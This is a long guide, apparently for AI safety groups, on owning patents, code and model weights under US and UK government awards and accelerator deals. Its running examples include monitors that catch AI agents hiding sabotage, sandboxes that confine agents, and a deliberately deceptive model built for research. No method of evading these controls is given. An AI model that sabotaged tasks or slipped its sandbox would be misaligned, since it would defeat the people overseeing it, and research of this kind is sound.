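Campbell Plastics, a small company, lost a patent because it didn't report its invention properly. In 1992 the Army hired the company to develop parts of a protective mask for aircrew. Campbell Plastics worked out a way to join the mask's parts by sonic welding, which uses high-frequency vibration, and applied for a patent in 1997. It had never listed the invention on the form its contract required. When the Army demanded title, the company replied that its progress reports and drawings had already described the technique. In *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004), the federal appeals court for patent cases sided with the Army, holding that fragments scattered through several documents were not disclosure because the agency needed one document from which it could identify the invention.

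A safety group could easily make the same mistake. Describing a new monitor in detail in its grant reports, with a link to the code, does not count as the invention disclosure that the clause requires, even if the group's programme officer has praised the work.

A group that discloses an invention on time and then gives up title keeps a free licence to use it. If the group misses the disclosure deadline and the agency takes title, the group has no right to that licence. Before 2018 the agency had to demand title within 60 days of learning about a missed deadline. The current clause has no time limit, so a missed deadline can still put a patent at risk when an investor's lawyers find it years later.

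Stanford University followed the reporting rules but did not get full ownership of an invention. Mark Holodniy joined Stanford in 1988 and signed a form agreeing to assign his inventions to the university. He then spent time at Cetus, a biotechnology company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. Cetus asked him to sign a visitor's agreement stating that he "will assign and do hereby assign" his inventions there to the company. His work led to a test for measuring HIV in blood, which Stanford developed further, partly with federal money, and patented. Stanford sued Roche, which had bought Cetus's business in the technique and sold HIV tests.

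The appeals court treated Holodniy's agreement with Stanford as a promise to transfer rights later. His agreement with Cetus transferred them as soon as they existed, so Cetus got them first. Stanford argued that Bayh-Dole gave it the rights anyway because federal money had supported the work. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2, because the Act lets a recipient keep an invention it already owns but does not take the invention from its inventor. Roche was therefore a co-owner, and Stanford could not sue it for using the patents.

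Groups should use the words "hereby assign" in their employment agreements, since the federal clause requires a written assignment but doesn't prescribe its wording. They should also read anything a researcher signs elsewhere. For example, a safety researcher who spends three weeks inside an AI company to study an unreleased model may sign a visitor's form. If it contains an assignment sentence like the one in Cetus's form, the company could get a share of the resulting patent.

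### March-in and revenue claims in 2026

No agency has ever exercised march-in rights. Agencies have received about a dozen requests since 1980 and declined them all, according to GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026). Several requests concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost $178,000 a year without insurance. The health department declined because the drug was already widely available and because it doubted that the long march-in process would lower the price before the patents expired.

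AI methods go out of date much faster than drugs, so delay would be a bigger obstacle. UNeMed's *Section by Section Analysis of the Bayh Dole Act* (2026) explains that appeals can suspend a march-in order. The statute requires this only for the grounds of non-use and public use, so an order on safety grounds could in principle take effect sooner. No court has ruled on how any of the four grounds works.

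The main dispute has been about price. The Act defines practical use of an invention as making its benefits available "on reasonable terms". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*, supporters of march-in take this to include a reasonable price, while opponents argue that Congress never meant to control prices and that putting a product on sale is enough. In December 2023 NIST published draft guidance that would have let agencies consider price. About 91% of the 51,762 public comments supported it, but every university that commented opposed it. By December 2025 NIST had not finished the guidance or set a date for doing so. It told GAO that agencies did not agree.

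The Trump administration has used the Act to pressure Harvard. According to MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the university on 8 August 2025 that his department was starting to license its patents to others and would take title to inventions Harvard had failed to disclose or claim on time. GAO's finding that no agency had exercised march-in rights came six months after this letter. A law-firm article on Mondaq reports that the executive branch has made several other inquiries to grant recipients about their inventions.

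Lutnick's threat to take title is a bigger concern for small groups than march-in. An agency can demand title if a group misses a deadline, whereas to march in it has to gather evidence and make a case about use, safety or manufacture. A group without a patent office is more likely than Harvard to miss a deadline.

Lutnick has also said that taxpayers should get half the profit from university patents. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied that the government already collects 20 times as much in tax from university research parks as it would get from half of university royalties (Zhang, 2025, *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*). In January 2026, Chan and Tierney still described the 50% share as a proposal, though they saw possible benefits in it (*Is the government's claim to university patent royalties a better deal*).

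NIST, part of the Commerce Department, had already moved some way towards the idea. In a call for funding applications issued on 24 September 2025, it warned that recipients might have to pay royalties or otherwise share revenue with the department, according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2025). A claim on revenue could cost a safety start-up much more than a claim on patent royalties, because it might include subscriptions to an unpatented monitoring service. NIST works on AI testing and standards, so safety groups are plausible applicants and should check for this term.

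In July 2026 the Commerce Department planned to require seven technology companies to give up equity in return for funding (Nitzberg, 2026, *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies as a condition*). The grants to small companies that Howell studied let founders keep all their shares, but founders can no longer assume that every federal award will.

### Why patents matter less for much safety work

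Many safety methods may not qualify for a patent. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down patents on using a computer as a go-between to reduce the risk that one side of a financial deal would fail to pay. The court asked whether the patents covered an abstract idea and, if so, whether they added anything inventive to it. It found that they covered an old, abstract idea and that running it on an ordinary computer was not inventive. The same test now applies to all software patents.

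In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a US appeals court rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. It held that applying established machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough to qualify for a patent. A patent on training a standard classifier to flag suspicious actions by AI agents would face the same objection, even if nobody had tried it before and it worked very well.

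In *Ex parte Desjardins*, a review panel at the US patent office accepted a method of training a model on new tasks while protecting what it had learned from earlier ones, because the panel saw this as an improvement in how the model itself works. By the same reasoning, a new training method that stops users from removing a model's safeguards might qualify. But courts don't have to follow the patent office, so an owner might have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether such a patent is valid.

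Patenting results also becomes harder as AI does more of the research, because US law requires a human inventor, as the appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). If a model came up with the monitoring method and a researcher only asked for ideas and ran the tests, the group may have nobody to name as the inventor.

Federal records don't show how often these problems arise. According to GAO, recipients gave unpatentability as the reason for 10.3% of the inventions they declined to keep, but iEdison lets them choose only between not new, obvious and not useful, with no option for an abstract idea. The most common reason, at 72.2%, was low commercial potential, which would probably apply to many safety methods.

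Bayh-Dole still covers some AI work. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, lists AI among the fields in which owners of federally funded patents should review their position. The Act's definition includes any invention that "may be patentable", so a group can't skip disclosure because it doubts that its invention is patentable under *Alice*. A disclosure takes a few hours, and a group that misses the deadline can lose both the patent and the right to use the invention.

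A group that wants everyone to use its method can disclose it to the agency, publish it and decline title. The agency could then claim title and apply for a patent, so the group should ask the agency to waive that right, especially if a charitable funder has banned patents on the same work. Publication also makes it harder for anyone else to patent the method later, which may be all the protection a six-person nonprofit needs.

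The group will usually have only the copyright in its code left to own, and Bayh-Dole doesn't cover copyright. Separate terms in the award give the government its rights to copy and share the code, and a group that never expects to file a patent should spend most of its legal budget on those terms.

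## Keeping software, data and model rights under US federal awards

A group's rights in its code depend mainly on the kind of federal award that paid for it. Under a grant, the group usually keeps the copyright and the government gets a broad licence. A defence contract splits the rights according to who paid for each piece of software, and a group can lose some of its rights through a paperwork mistake. Small companies get better terms through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. In an Other Transaction, most of the terms are negotiable.

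### Grants and civilian contracts

Section 200.315 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers most grants, allows recipients to hold the copyright in anything they create with the money. The agency gets a free, permanent, non-exclusive licence to copy, publish and use the work for federal purposes, and can authorise others to do the same. Since October 2024 the rule has also stated that agencies can require recipients to put their work in a public repository.

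If a nonprofit writes a sabotage monitor with a National Science Foundation grant, the Department of Energy can run the monitor in its laboratories and pay another company to adapt it, without paying the nonprofit for a licence. The government's licence doesn't cover a bank's own use, so the nonprofit can still charge a bank. But the nonprofit can't truthfully promise any customer sole use. If an agency published the source code, the nonprofit would keep its copyright but lose any trade secret in the code.

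The government can also obtain and use the data from a grant. If an agency relies on published findings for a regulation, members of the public can request the data behind them under freedom of information law. Trade secrets are exempt, and so is material that researchers need to keep confidential until they publish it. A group whose tests support a new AI rule might have to argue that its secret test questions are exempt.

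Section 200.315 doesn't mention model weights. They may count as data even if nobody can hold copyright in them. A group that plans to train a deliberately deceptive model should settle with the agency before the award whether it must hand over or publish the weights.

When civilian agencies buy research under a contract, their standard clause normally gives the government unlimited rights in data first produced under that contract. The contractor can claim copyright in journal articles without asking, but needs written permission to claim it in software. A group hired to build an AI test under such a contract should ask for that permission before it starts work.

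### Defence contracts and who paid for the software

The Pentagon's standard clauses set three main levels of rights. The two sides can also negotiate something in between.

| Who paid for development | Government's rights | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited | Use, change and release the work for any purpose, and let anyone else do so |
| Both sides | Government-purpose | Use and share it for government work, including with competing contractors, but not for commercial use; normally becomes unlimited after five years |
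| The group alone | Restricted (software) or limited (technical data) | Run software on one computer at a time and make backups; use data inside the government; share either only in narrow cases |

The group owns the code in all three cases, but ownership is worth much less when the government has unlimited rights. The Pentagon could give the monitor to a competitor, which could then sell it to banks.

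Funding counts as private if nobody charged the work's costs to a government contract, so charitable grants and investors' money qualify. A company's own research paid for through overheads also qualifies, even though federal contracts help cover those overheads.

The test applies to the smallest part of a program that the two sides can practicably separate. If a charity paid for the monitor and a defence contract pays an engineer to rewrite one component, the government should get greater rights only in that component. The group must be able to prove where the new work begins. It could do this with a version history that links each change to a budget, but probably not with a single folder that three projects have edited.

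Two exceptions matter to safety groups. The government gets unlimited rights to test results and analyses that the contract specifically orders, regardless of who paid for the system being tested. If a group already licenses its software to the public, the Pentagon normally accepts the group's usual commercial licence for it. A start-up with paying customers therefore begins its first defence contract in a stronger position than one with only a prototype.

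Model weights don't fit these rules neatly, because the rules treat software and technical data separately and weights resemble both. If investors pay to train a detector and the Pentagon pays to fine-tune it, the final weights combine privately and federally funded work that nobody can separate. The group should save and date a copy of the weights before the contract begins, so it can at least claim the earlier version as its own.

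### Lists and labels

To keep restrictions on software it delivers, a group has to do two things. It must list the restricted items in its proposal, and it must put the correct label on each item when it delivers it. A list for the imaginary sabotage project might contain these entries:

| Item | Who paid | Rights the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Log reader, version 1.2 | A charity | Restricted |
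| Detector weights saved on 1 March | Investors | Restricted |
| Alert dashboard | A charity paid for the first half, and the contract will pay for the rest | Government-purpose |
| 400 test questions | A charity | Limited |

If the group leaves the log reader off the list, it can add the entry after the award only if it has new information or made an honest mistake. A mistake doesn't qualify if the entry would have materially affected the choice of winner. If the group can't add the entry, it can't deliver the log reader with a restrictive label.

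The Pentagon presumes that it has unlimited rights in anything delivered without a label restricting its use. An engineer could trigger this presumption by uploading the log reader to a government repository without the required label. The group then has six months to ask for permission to add the label. It must show that the omission was accidental and the restriction justified, and it can't hold the government responsible for copies that officials shared in the meantime.

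It is safer not to deliver background software at all. A group can often run its private tools on its own computers and deliver only the results. It should check the contract for a "deferred ordering" clause, which lets the government demand software and data generated under the contract for up to three years after it accepts the work.

### Better protection for small companies

SBIR gives a small company much stronger rights than an ordinary defence contract does. Even if the government pays for all the work, for a fixed period it gets only limited rights in the technical data and restricted rights in the software, roughly what it would get if the company had paid for everything itself.

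The length of that period has changed. SBTC (2021), a small-business group, set out two versions in its mark-up of the Pentagon's SBIR terms. The first protected the company for five years after the project ended, then gave the government unlimited rights. The second protected the company for 20 years from the award, then gave the government only government-purpose rights. The 20-year version follows a 2019 policy of the Small Business Administration, which oversees SBIR. Few AI monitoring tools will still be worth anything after 20 years, so this is close to permanent protection for a safety start-up. Companies with older awards should check which version they signed.

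The company still has to label its work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has a sample SBIR agreement called *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2023). It requires the label to include the award number, the company's name and address, and the dates on which protection starts and ends. Anyone who copies the protected material must copy the label too.

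Congress let the legal authority for SBIR lapse on 30 September 2025. Agencies need that authority to make new awards, so a company should confirm that the agency can make one before hiring anyone in expectation of it. Companies with earlier awards keep their data rights, because those rights come from agreements already signed.

Only for-profit companies can receive SBIR awards. A nonprofit can work as a subcontractor, or as the research partner in the related Small Business Technology Transfer programme. In either case, its contract with the company should state who owns the code.

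### Why Other Transactions are different

The Bayh-Dole Act doesn't cover Other Transactions because they don't meet its definition of a "funding agreement", as Wulf (2023), a government-contracts lawyer, explains. The usual rules on software and data don't apply automatically either. Kelly (2019) calls these agreements "catnip" for technology companies, which hope to protect what they already own and profit from what they develop.

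The same freedom lets an agency leave out protections for the public. In a briefing on federal deals for COVID-19 vaccines, KEI (2020) asked whether Other Transactions would keep safeguards such as march-in rights. If the Pentagon funded a sabotage monitor through an Other Transaction without march-in rights, it might have no power to make the owner license the monitor to other AI developers.

DARPA restores much of Bayh-Dole by contract. Under its 2023 sample agreement, the company keeps its patents, and the government gets a free licence and march-in rights. The company has four months to disclose an invention instead of two, but only eight months instead of two years to decide whether to keep ownership.

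Some of the other terms in the sample could surprise a start-up:

- **Foreign buyers.** The company must give DARPA 60 days' notice before it transfers the technology to a foreign firm, and can't go ahead without a decision. Selling the company counts as a transfer. The duty lasts for an agreed number of years after the project ends. A company that ignores it must refund DARPA's money and give the government a licence to use the technology for any purpose.
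- **Foreign owners.** A US company can count as foreign. DARPA includes businesses that foreign people or firms own or substantially control, so an investment round could turn a potential partner into a foreign firm.
- **Publication.** The company needs written approval before it publishes information from the project. The sample exempts open-source releases from one part of the review process but not clearly from the general ban, so a group that plans to release code should ask for an explicit exemption.

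The foreign-transfer and publication terms could both interfere with open-source work, because anyone abroad can download public code. If an agency wants open code, the agreement should state that the group can release it without giving notice each time.

Most safety groups can get a prototype agreement without contributing their own money. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025), the parent document for a series of fast research calls, sets out the legal conditions. A team can qualify if a nonprofit research institution or a "nontraditional" contractor plays a significant part. Nearly every AI start-up is nontraditional, meaning it has not done defence work under the full federal cost accounting standards in the past year. A team that doesn't qualify may have to pay a third of the cost. It can count intellectual property towards that third only if the property has an established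 market value.

Small groups have less room to negotiate in practice than the law allows. DARPA aims to sign these agreements within 120 days of announcing a topic and can drop a winner that takes too long. DARPA's *Cathode Advancements in Science and Technology for Oxygen Resistance (CASTOR)* (2026), a related call on spacecraft engines, treated applicants that proposed no changes to the model agreement as having accepted it in principle. A group therefore needs a lawyer before it applies.

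DARPA also judges proposals on whether any intellectual property restrictions the applicant wants would significantly limit the government's ability to put the technology to use. A long list of closed background software could therefore lead DARPA to reject an application.

### CLARA, an award that asked for open code

DARPA's CLARA programme (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) used an Other Transaction to ask for openness. The programme combines machine learning with automated reasoning, which is software that draws conclusions by formal logic. It aims to produce an AI system that can give a proof of each answer that people can follow. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), the usual industry approach of attaching a reasoning tool to a language model gives only weak assurance.

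This is safety research, but some safety groups would refuse to support its military uses. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) lists possible applications that include medical guidance, supply chains and the "kill web", the linked military systems that find and attack targets. One of his examples is a built-in rule against choosing a target too close to a school bus.

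Each winning team could receive up to $2 million over two years, in fixed payments for completed milestones. The programme has a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. The $2 million cap includes up to $60,000 in prizes for two hackathons, and only the top team at each event gets paid. A team that wins neither can receive at most $1.94 million.

DARPA split the work between teams that develop methods and teams that build a shared library to make the methods work together, and no organisation can do both. It expected every methods team to sign an agreement with every library team. At the hackathons, each methods team can potentially use all the tools in the library, so a company's competitors could be working with its code within the first phase.

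The general terms of the parent announcement would suit a company that wants to sell software. DARPA expected winners to own their results and use them commercially, while the government took a negotiated licence. For CLARA, DARPA added in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that software and algorithms developed during the programme "should be open sourced", and it described the programme's focus as "open IP".

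Section I.H of the solicitation covers the licence. *DARPA Is Funding AI You Can Actually Prove Works* (Almeida, 2026) first says that teams must use Apache 2.0, but later says that they must use a business-friendly licence, preferably Apache 2.0. The difference matters to a company with patents because Apache 2.0 includes a patent licence, while MIT, another permissive licence, contains no express patent terms. A team should check section I.H and its signed agreement rather than rely on a summary.

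DARPA's answer on open source covered software developed "over the course of the program", which suggests that older code could stay closed. But a new tool that runs only with its owner's private software would be of little use in a shared library. A team with valuable background code could separate that code from the new tool, so that others can replace it with their own. The team should list the private code in its proposal and explain how other teams can test the tool without it.

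DARPA was more flexible about data. When one applicant asked whether it could test its system on a proprietary problem, DARPA expressed a "very strong preference" for open data, because teams would show their results to one another, but did not rule out private data. A company could use public data for the shared demonstrations and keep its customers' records for separate tests that it pays for itself.

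CLARA's status as fundamental research should make publication easier, because Pentagon policy is to leave the results of such research unrestricted as far as possible. Under the parent announcement, applicants had to explain which unclassified tasks were fundamental research and which would produce controlled information. That explanation matters to a group that wants to publish, because DARPA warned that some awards would need its permission before any release. Foreign researchers could take part, including Chinese citizens on US work visas, but DARPA reviews key staff on fundamental research awards for foreign influence.

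CLARA closed to new applicants on 17 April 2026. DARPA (2026) planned to make the awards by 16 June and start work on 22 June. The parent announcement closed on 29 September.

### What groups outside universities can apply for

The National Science Foundation's $1.5 billion X-Labs programme is meant for independent teams, but neither of its first two topics is AI safety. The topic on scientific instruments includes AI for imaging, which would not cover a monitor for AI agents. NSF said it would add topics in areas where US competitiveness is a priority. A safety group might fit a later topic on reliable or secure AI, if NSF announces one.

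NSF plans large, multi-year awards and wants X-Labs to take technology from early ideas to products that private investors will fund. This suggests that some teams will be able to keep valuable software closed, but the launch announcement didn't set ownership terms. X-Labs uses Other Transactions, so an applicant can't assume that Bayh-Dole or the grant rule on copyright will apply. The applicant should ask for the model agreement before assembling a team, and check whether the milestones include releasing code.

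AI Forge is a better match in subject, but its latest call was only for US universities, so a nonprofit would have to ask a university applicant whether the call allows outside partners. If it does, the nonprofit and the university should agree in writing on who owns the code before the university submits the proposal. The copyright rule for ordinary federal grants covers both the main recipient and partners that receive part of the money, so a nonprofit has a good argument for keeping the copyright in what its staff write.

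## Taking British government money

British government funders usually let a research group own what it makes, but their conditions differ. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one scheme that required open-source software and another that took a licence instead. The Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has terms that range from requiring open licences to allowing closed commercial code. Some groups outside universities could apply to all three schemes, but only ARIA still has a call open.

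### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

In 2024 UK AISI offered up to £200,000 per project for research on protecting society from the effects of AI, for example on health services or the media, rather than on making the models safer. Companies and charities could lead projects from the UK, and partners abroad could receive up to 30% of the money. An independent researcher needed an employer that could host the grant.

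Under the terms in UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, each recipient owned the intellectual property it generated. In return, recipients had to make "every reasonable effort" to share their knowledge with the public and release any software under an open-source licence. A group could have argued that releasing a program that attacks AI models would not be reasonable. A written exemption from UK Research and Innovation, the public funder that administered the grants and could agree different terms, would have been safer.

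UK AISI didn't name a licence, so a company could have chosen a copyleft one. It selected 20 projects and closed the scheme to new applicants. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered grants of the same maximum size but only to academic institutions and nonprofits, according to its *Grants*.

### The Alignment Project's licence

Recipients of money from UK AISI's Alignment Project also own what they produce. But the project takes a non-exclusive, royalty-free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). US agencies take a similar licence under their grants, but only for federal purposes. UK AISI's description of its licence includes no such limit.

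This matters because the project's backers include AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If a nonprofit used the grant to write a sabotage monitor, the project could in principle let any of these companies use it for free. That might be good for safety, but the nonprofit could no longer count on charging its most likely customers. UK AISI told applicants that the funding agreement was typically not negotiable, so such a nonprofit should ask before it applies who can pass the licence on, and to whom.

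The group can also keep valuable code out of the funded project. Under the standard agreement from DSIT, UK AISI's parent department, such code counts as background IP even if the group writes it during the grant, as long as it has no connection with the funded work. The group would need to keep separate records, as it would under a US award.

UK AISI said it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. That organisation may be the "recipient" that owns the results, which is the same risk independent researchers run with a fiscal sponsor.

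Nonprofits typically received grants. Companies could apply too, but UK AISI said they might receive venture capital in exchange for shares. It listed no exception to the project's licence for companies funded this way, so a founder should ask whether the company would have to grant the licence as well as give up shares. The next investor will want to know.

### Subsidy limits and late payment

British subsidy law is meant to stop the government from giving some businesses an unfair advantage. It applies to any "enterprise", which means an organisation that offers goods or services on a market, whatever its legal form. A nonprofit that sells a monitoring service could therefore count as an enterprise, while a university doing basic research without commercial sales would not.

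An enterprise can receive up to £315,000 in "minimal financial assistance" over three financial years, the current one and the two before it, without a full subsidy assessment. The limit applies to the total from all British public bodies. A start-up that has already received £200,000 can receive only £115,000 more this way, far less than the £1 million the Alignment Project could offer. The law allows larger subsidies if the public body assesses them properly, but UK AISI warned enterprises over the limit that they might be ineligible. Private investment isn't a subsidy, which may be one reason the project directed companies towards venture capital.

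The department's grant agreement is stricter still. Recipients must not carry out economic activity as part of the funded work, or let the grant subsidise their other business. Under these terms, a company could study how agents hide sabotage but couldn't use the grant to build a product it planned to sell.

The department also pays in arrears, so a group has to spend its own money first. Suppose a nonprofit spends £40,000 a month from January. It must pay January's costs before claiming them, and the claim is due by the tenth working day of February. The department then pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Even if approval is immediate, the money may not arrive until mid-March, by which time the nonprofit will have spent about £100,000. UK AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional circumstances, and a small group should ask for it before signing.

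If the nonprofit wants to fill the gap with another grant for the same work, it must tell the department, which can refuse to let it accept the money.

### Who decided what recipients could publish

The Alignment Project had no single publication rule because it had several funders. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria and attach extra terms for companies, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Recipients might also sign different agreements depending on their funder. UK AISI expected ordinary reporting rules to apply to most grants, but said projects with venture funding might have to protect commercial or sensitive information.

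This flexibility let the project combine public, charitable and commercial money, but it left applicants unsure what they could publish. UK AISI advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. Applicants would do better to check before accepting the money, because a group that has already hired staff with it has little power to object.

### The first round, and no second one in 2026

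The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It described three of the funded projects in detail. University professors led two of them. The third recipient was LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is trying to build an AI system that explains and checks hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own.

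OpenAI's $7.5 million was about a fifth of the £27 million total. The timing supports OpenAI's assurance that this money did not influence selection. Applications had closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its grant, which it said would pay for more projects that had already passed review. The same assurance would be less reliable in a later round, because applicants would know from the start that OpenAI was a funder and might avoid proposing work that could embarrass it.

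When UK AISI announced the winners, it said the next round would open in the summer. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now carries a notice that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute does expect to run more "academic grant programs", but a nonprofit or company shouldn't budget for these grants until UK AISI confirms that groups outside universities can apply.

### ARIA's open toolkit

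ARIA set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Under the original plan, some teams would write tools for describing a system and proving that it was safe. A single research centre would develop AI that could use those tools, and other teams would apply the results to areas such as energy and healthcare.

The February 2025 call for toolkit software, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams. ARIA mainly wanted software development organisations, so a small company could have been a strong applicant. But it would have had little to sell afterwards except its expertise:

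- **Software** had to carry both the MIT licence and Apache 2.0, so that users could choose either.
- **Other material** had to carry CC BY.
- **Patents** were allowed, but the owner had to make a non-aggression pledge, which is a promise not to use them against others.

Without the pledge, a company could have given away its code under the MIT licence, which has no express patent terms, and then sued people for running it.

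ARIA wanted ideas to move freely between teams. It also hoped the toolkit would become the basis of an international system for checking whether AI complies with agreed rules. Governments and companies that don't trust one another are unlikely to rely on a tool that only its owner can inspect.

### The research centre that ARIA cancelled

ARIA planned to award £18 million to one organisation for the programme's machine-learning work, called Technical Area 2. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's June call, excluded for-profit companies and barred universities from hosting the centre directly. ARIA did not expect either to meet its standards for governance and security.

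The April call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), gives more of the reasoning. If the research succeeded, people could misuse the resulting AI, so someone would have to decide when to publish a method, license it or release model weights. ARIA wanted those decisions made by a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity, and asked applicants how they would keep future profits from compromising that mission. It didn't explain what universities lacked, though model weights are hard to guard on a campus where researchers share work freely.

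A company or university could still create a nonprofit to host the centre. The nonprofit could share its parent's brand and staff and sign licensing agreements with it, but it needed its own board and legal structure. Applicants also had to show at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders.

ARIA set no intellectual property rule for the centre, because requiring it to publish would have defeated the purpose of its security. Applicants had to propose their own rules for when to patent an invention, keep it secret or release it. They also had to explain how they would stop the technology from leaving the nonprofit through a spin-off or an exclusive licence. These questions are useful for any safety group whose results could be dangerous, whoever is paying.

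ARIA dropped its plan for the centre in late 2025, after applications had closed on 1 October. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, AI had progressed faster than expected, and ARIA moved the £18 million elsewhere in the programme. It decided that a broader toolkit for the next generation of AI would achieve more than specialised systems built to use the original toolkit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for applicants now lists the area as "cancelled as part of a strategic pivot".

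ARIA warned in April that it might fund nobody. Even so, it paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and each full application was 30 to 50 pages long. Setting up a new legal entity for a single government award is worthwhile only if the entity would be worth having without the award.

### Closed code with open proofs

ARIA reused the name Technical Area 2 for work on cybersecurity. It is now funding eight projects with £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Teams use AI to write important software and a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the software has certain security properties. An independent team then tries to break the software.

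Start-ups can apply, and the terms suit them much better than the toolkit's terms do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the May 2026 call, lets teams own the systems and tools they build and doesn't require them to release them. Teams must publish their proofs and their specifications, which state exactly what the software is supposed to do. ARIA's reason is that outsiders can't trust a proof they can't inspect.

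Suppose a company builds a sandbox, a closed environment that stops an AI agent from changing files elsewhere on a computer. The company would publish the rule that the agent can't write outside its own folder and the proof that the sandbox enforces it, and could sell the sandbox itself. But some verification tools mix the proof into the program's source code, so publishing the proof could reveal much of the code. The company should agree with ARIA on what counts as a proof before it chooses its tools.

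The company must also take steps to sell or deploy the system within 12 months of the project's end. If it doesn't, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require an open or permissive licence. This resembles US march-in rights, but with a fixed deadline and a much simpler test. It also addresses a weakness of private ownership in safety work, where a company can fail to sell a useful tool and still keep everyone else from using it.

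ARIA doesn't negotiate its funding terms. Its standard terms add several conditions, and the 2024 version, ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), includes these:

- **Foreign buyers.** If a British company sells the funded technology to an American AI developer for £2 million, it must secure another £500,000 for ARIA. The same 25% fee applies to income from the technology if the company itself becomes foreign, so moving its headquarters to please American investors could be expensive.
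- **Government prices.** British government bodies must pay no more than any other customer for the same quantity. A company that gives its product to charities for free might have to offer the government the same deal.
- **Spin-outs.** A nonprofit that transfers its results to a new company can take no more than 10% of the shares before outside investment, or a capped royalty instead. This is good for the founders but limits how much the nonprofit can earn from their success.
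- **Publication.** The group must tell ARIA before publishing, if practicable 30 days ahead and always at least 48 hours. This gives ARIA time to suggest a patent application, but not a veto.

ARIA also has a template for contract research, under which it pays for the work and gets a licence to the results and discounted prices for government bodies (ARIA, 2024). Buying research at a market price is generally not a subsidy, so a company near the £315,000 subsidy limit should ask whether a contract is possible.

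### What a small company could keep

| Programme | What the company could keep | What it had to give |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Copyright, patents and income from support | An open-source licence to its software |
| Alignment Project | Ownership, and closed code if its funder agreed | Usually shares, and perhaps a licence that the project could pass on |
| ARIA toolkit | Copyright, and patents it had promised not to enforce | Permissive licences to everything |
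| ARIA's cancelled research centre | Only what it could license from a separate nonprofit | Control of the research |
| ARIA cybersecurity | Closed code and tools, if it acted within 12 months | Specifications, proofs and a fee on foreign deals |

A company that makes its money installing and supporting software would have lost little under the Systemic grants. For a company that depends on closed code, ARIA's cybersecurity terms are the best of these, but only some safety products qualify. A company could plausibly prove that a sandbox never lets an agent write to the wrong folder, but it would struggle to prove that a neural network always recognises sabotage, because nobody can yet define sabotage precisely.

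## Joining an accelerator or selling shares

Investors normally buy shares in the company, which keeps its intellectual property, but they can still get a say in how the company uses that property. The National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body, publishes template agreements that many investors start from. One optional clause stops a company from selling or licensing important technology outside its ordinary business unless the investors' director on the board approves. Founders who wanted to release their main program under the MIT licence might need that director's approval.

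### Setting up the company and giving it the code

The group first needs a company that can sell shares, and an investor may require it to be incorporated in certain countries. Y Combinator, the best-known start-up accelerator, invests only in corporations formed in the United States, Canada, the Cayman Islands or Singapore, according to Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal*. A London start-up would have to create a parent company in one of those countries to own the British one. The founders can choose which company holds the patents and code. If ARIA paid for any of the work, they should ask it about the move first, because under its standard terms it charges a fee when a British company becomes foreign.

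The new company doesn't automatically own what its founders wrote before it existed. Each founder signs an agreement that transfers the earlier work, usually in return for shares, and another that covers future work. Both should use the words "hereby assign", because a promise to assign later can lose to someone else's immediate assignment, as Stanford discovered. Founders usually earn their shares over about four years, so one who leaves after 18 months gives up the rest, while the company keeps the code that founder assigned to it.

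Founders can transfer only what they own. Suppose two researchers wrote a sabotage monitor while working at a nonprofit, a friend fixed its log reader over a weekend, and a contractor built the dashboard. Under US law the nonprofit probably owns the monitor, the friend owns the fixes, and the contractor owns the dashboard, unless they agreed otherwise in writing. The company needs all three to sign over their rights, and the nonprofit may have to charge for its part. These signatures are much easier to get before the company has raised a large sum.

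### Which programmes take shares

Seven programmes that safety founders use, or could use, differ mainly in whether they invest.

| Programme | Does it take shares? | Money | Most recent cohort or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator | Yes, 7% plus an amount set later | $500,000 | Fall 2026 |
| Seldon Lab | Yes | Up to $500,000 | January to April 2026 |
| Safe AI Fund | Yes, about 1% at first | $100,000 | Terms from its 2025 launch |
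| Halcyon Futures | Only when it invests | Up to $3M for nonprofits and $5M for companies, sometimes more | No fixed cohorts |
| Catalyze Impact | Investors in its network can buy shares | Depends on the donor or investor | Funding rounds in February 2025 |
| 5050, run by Fifty Years | No | None | March 2026 |
| Constellation Founders Residency | No | None | January to July 2027 |

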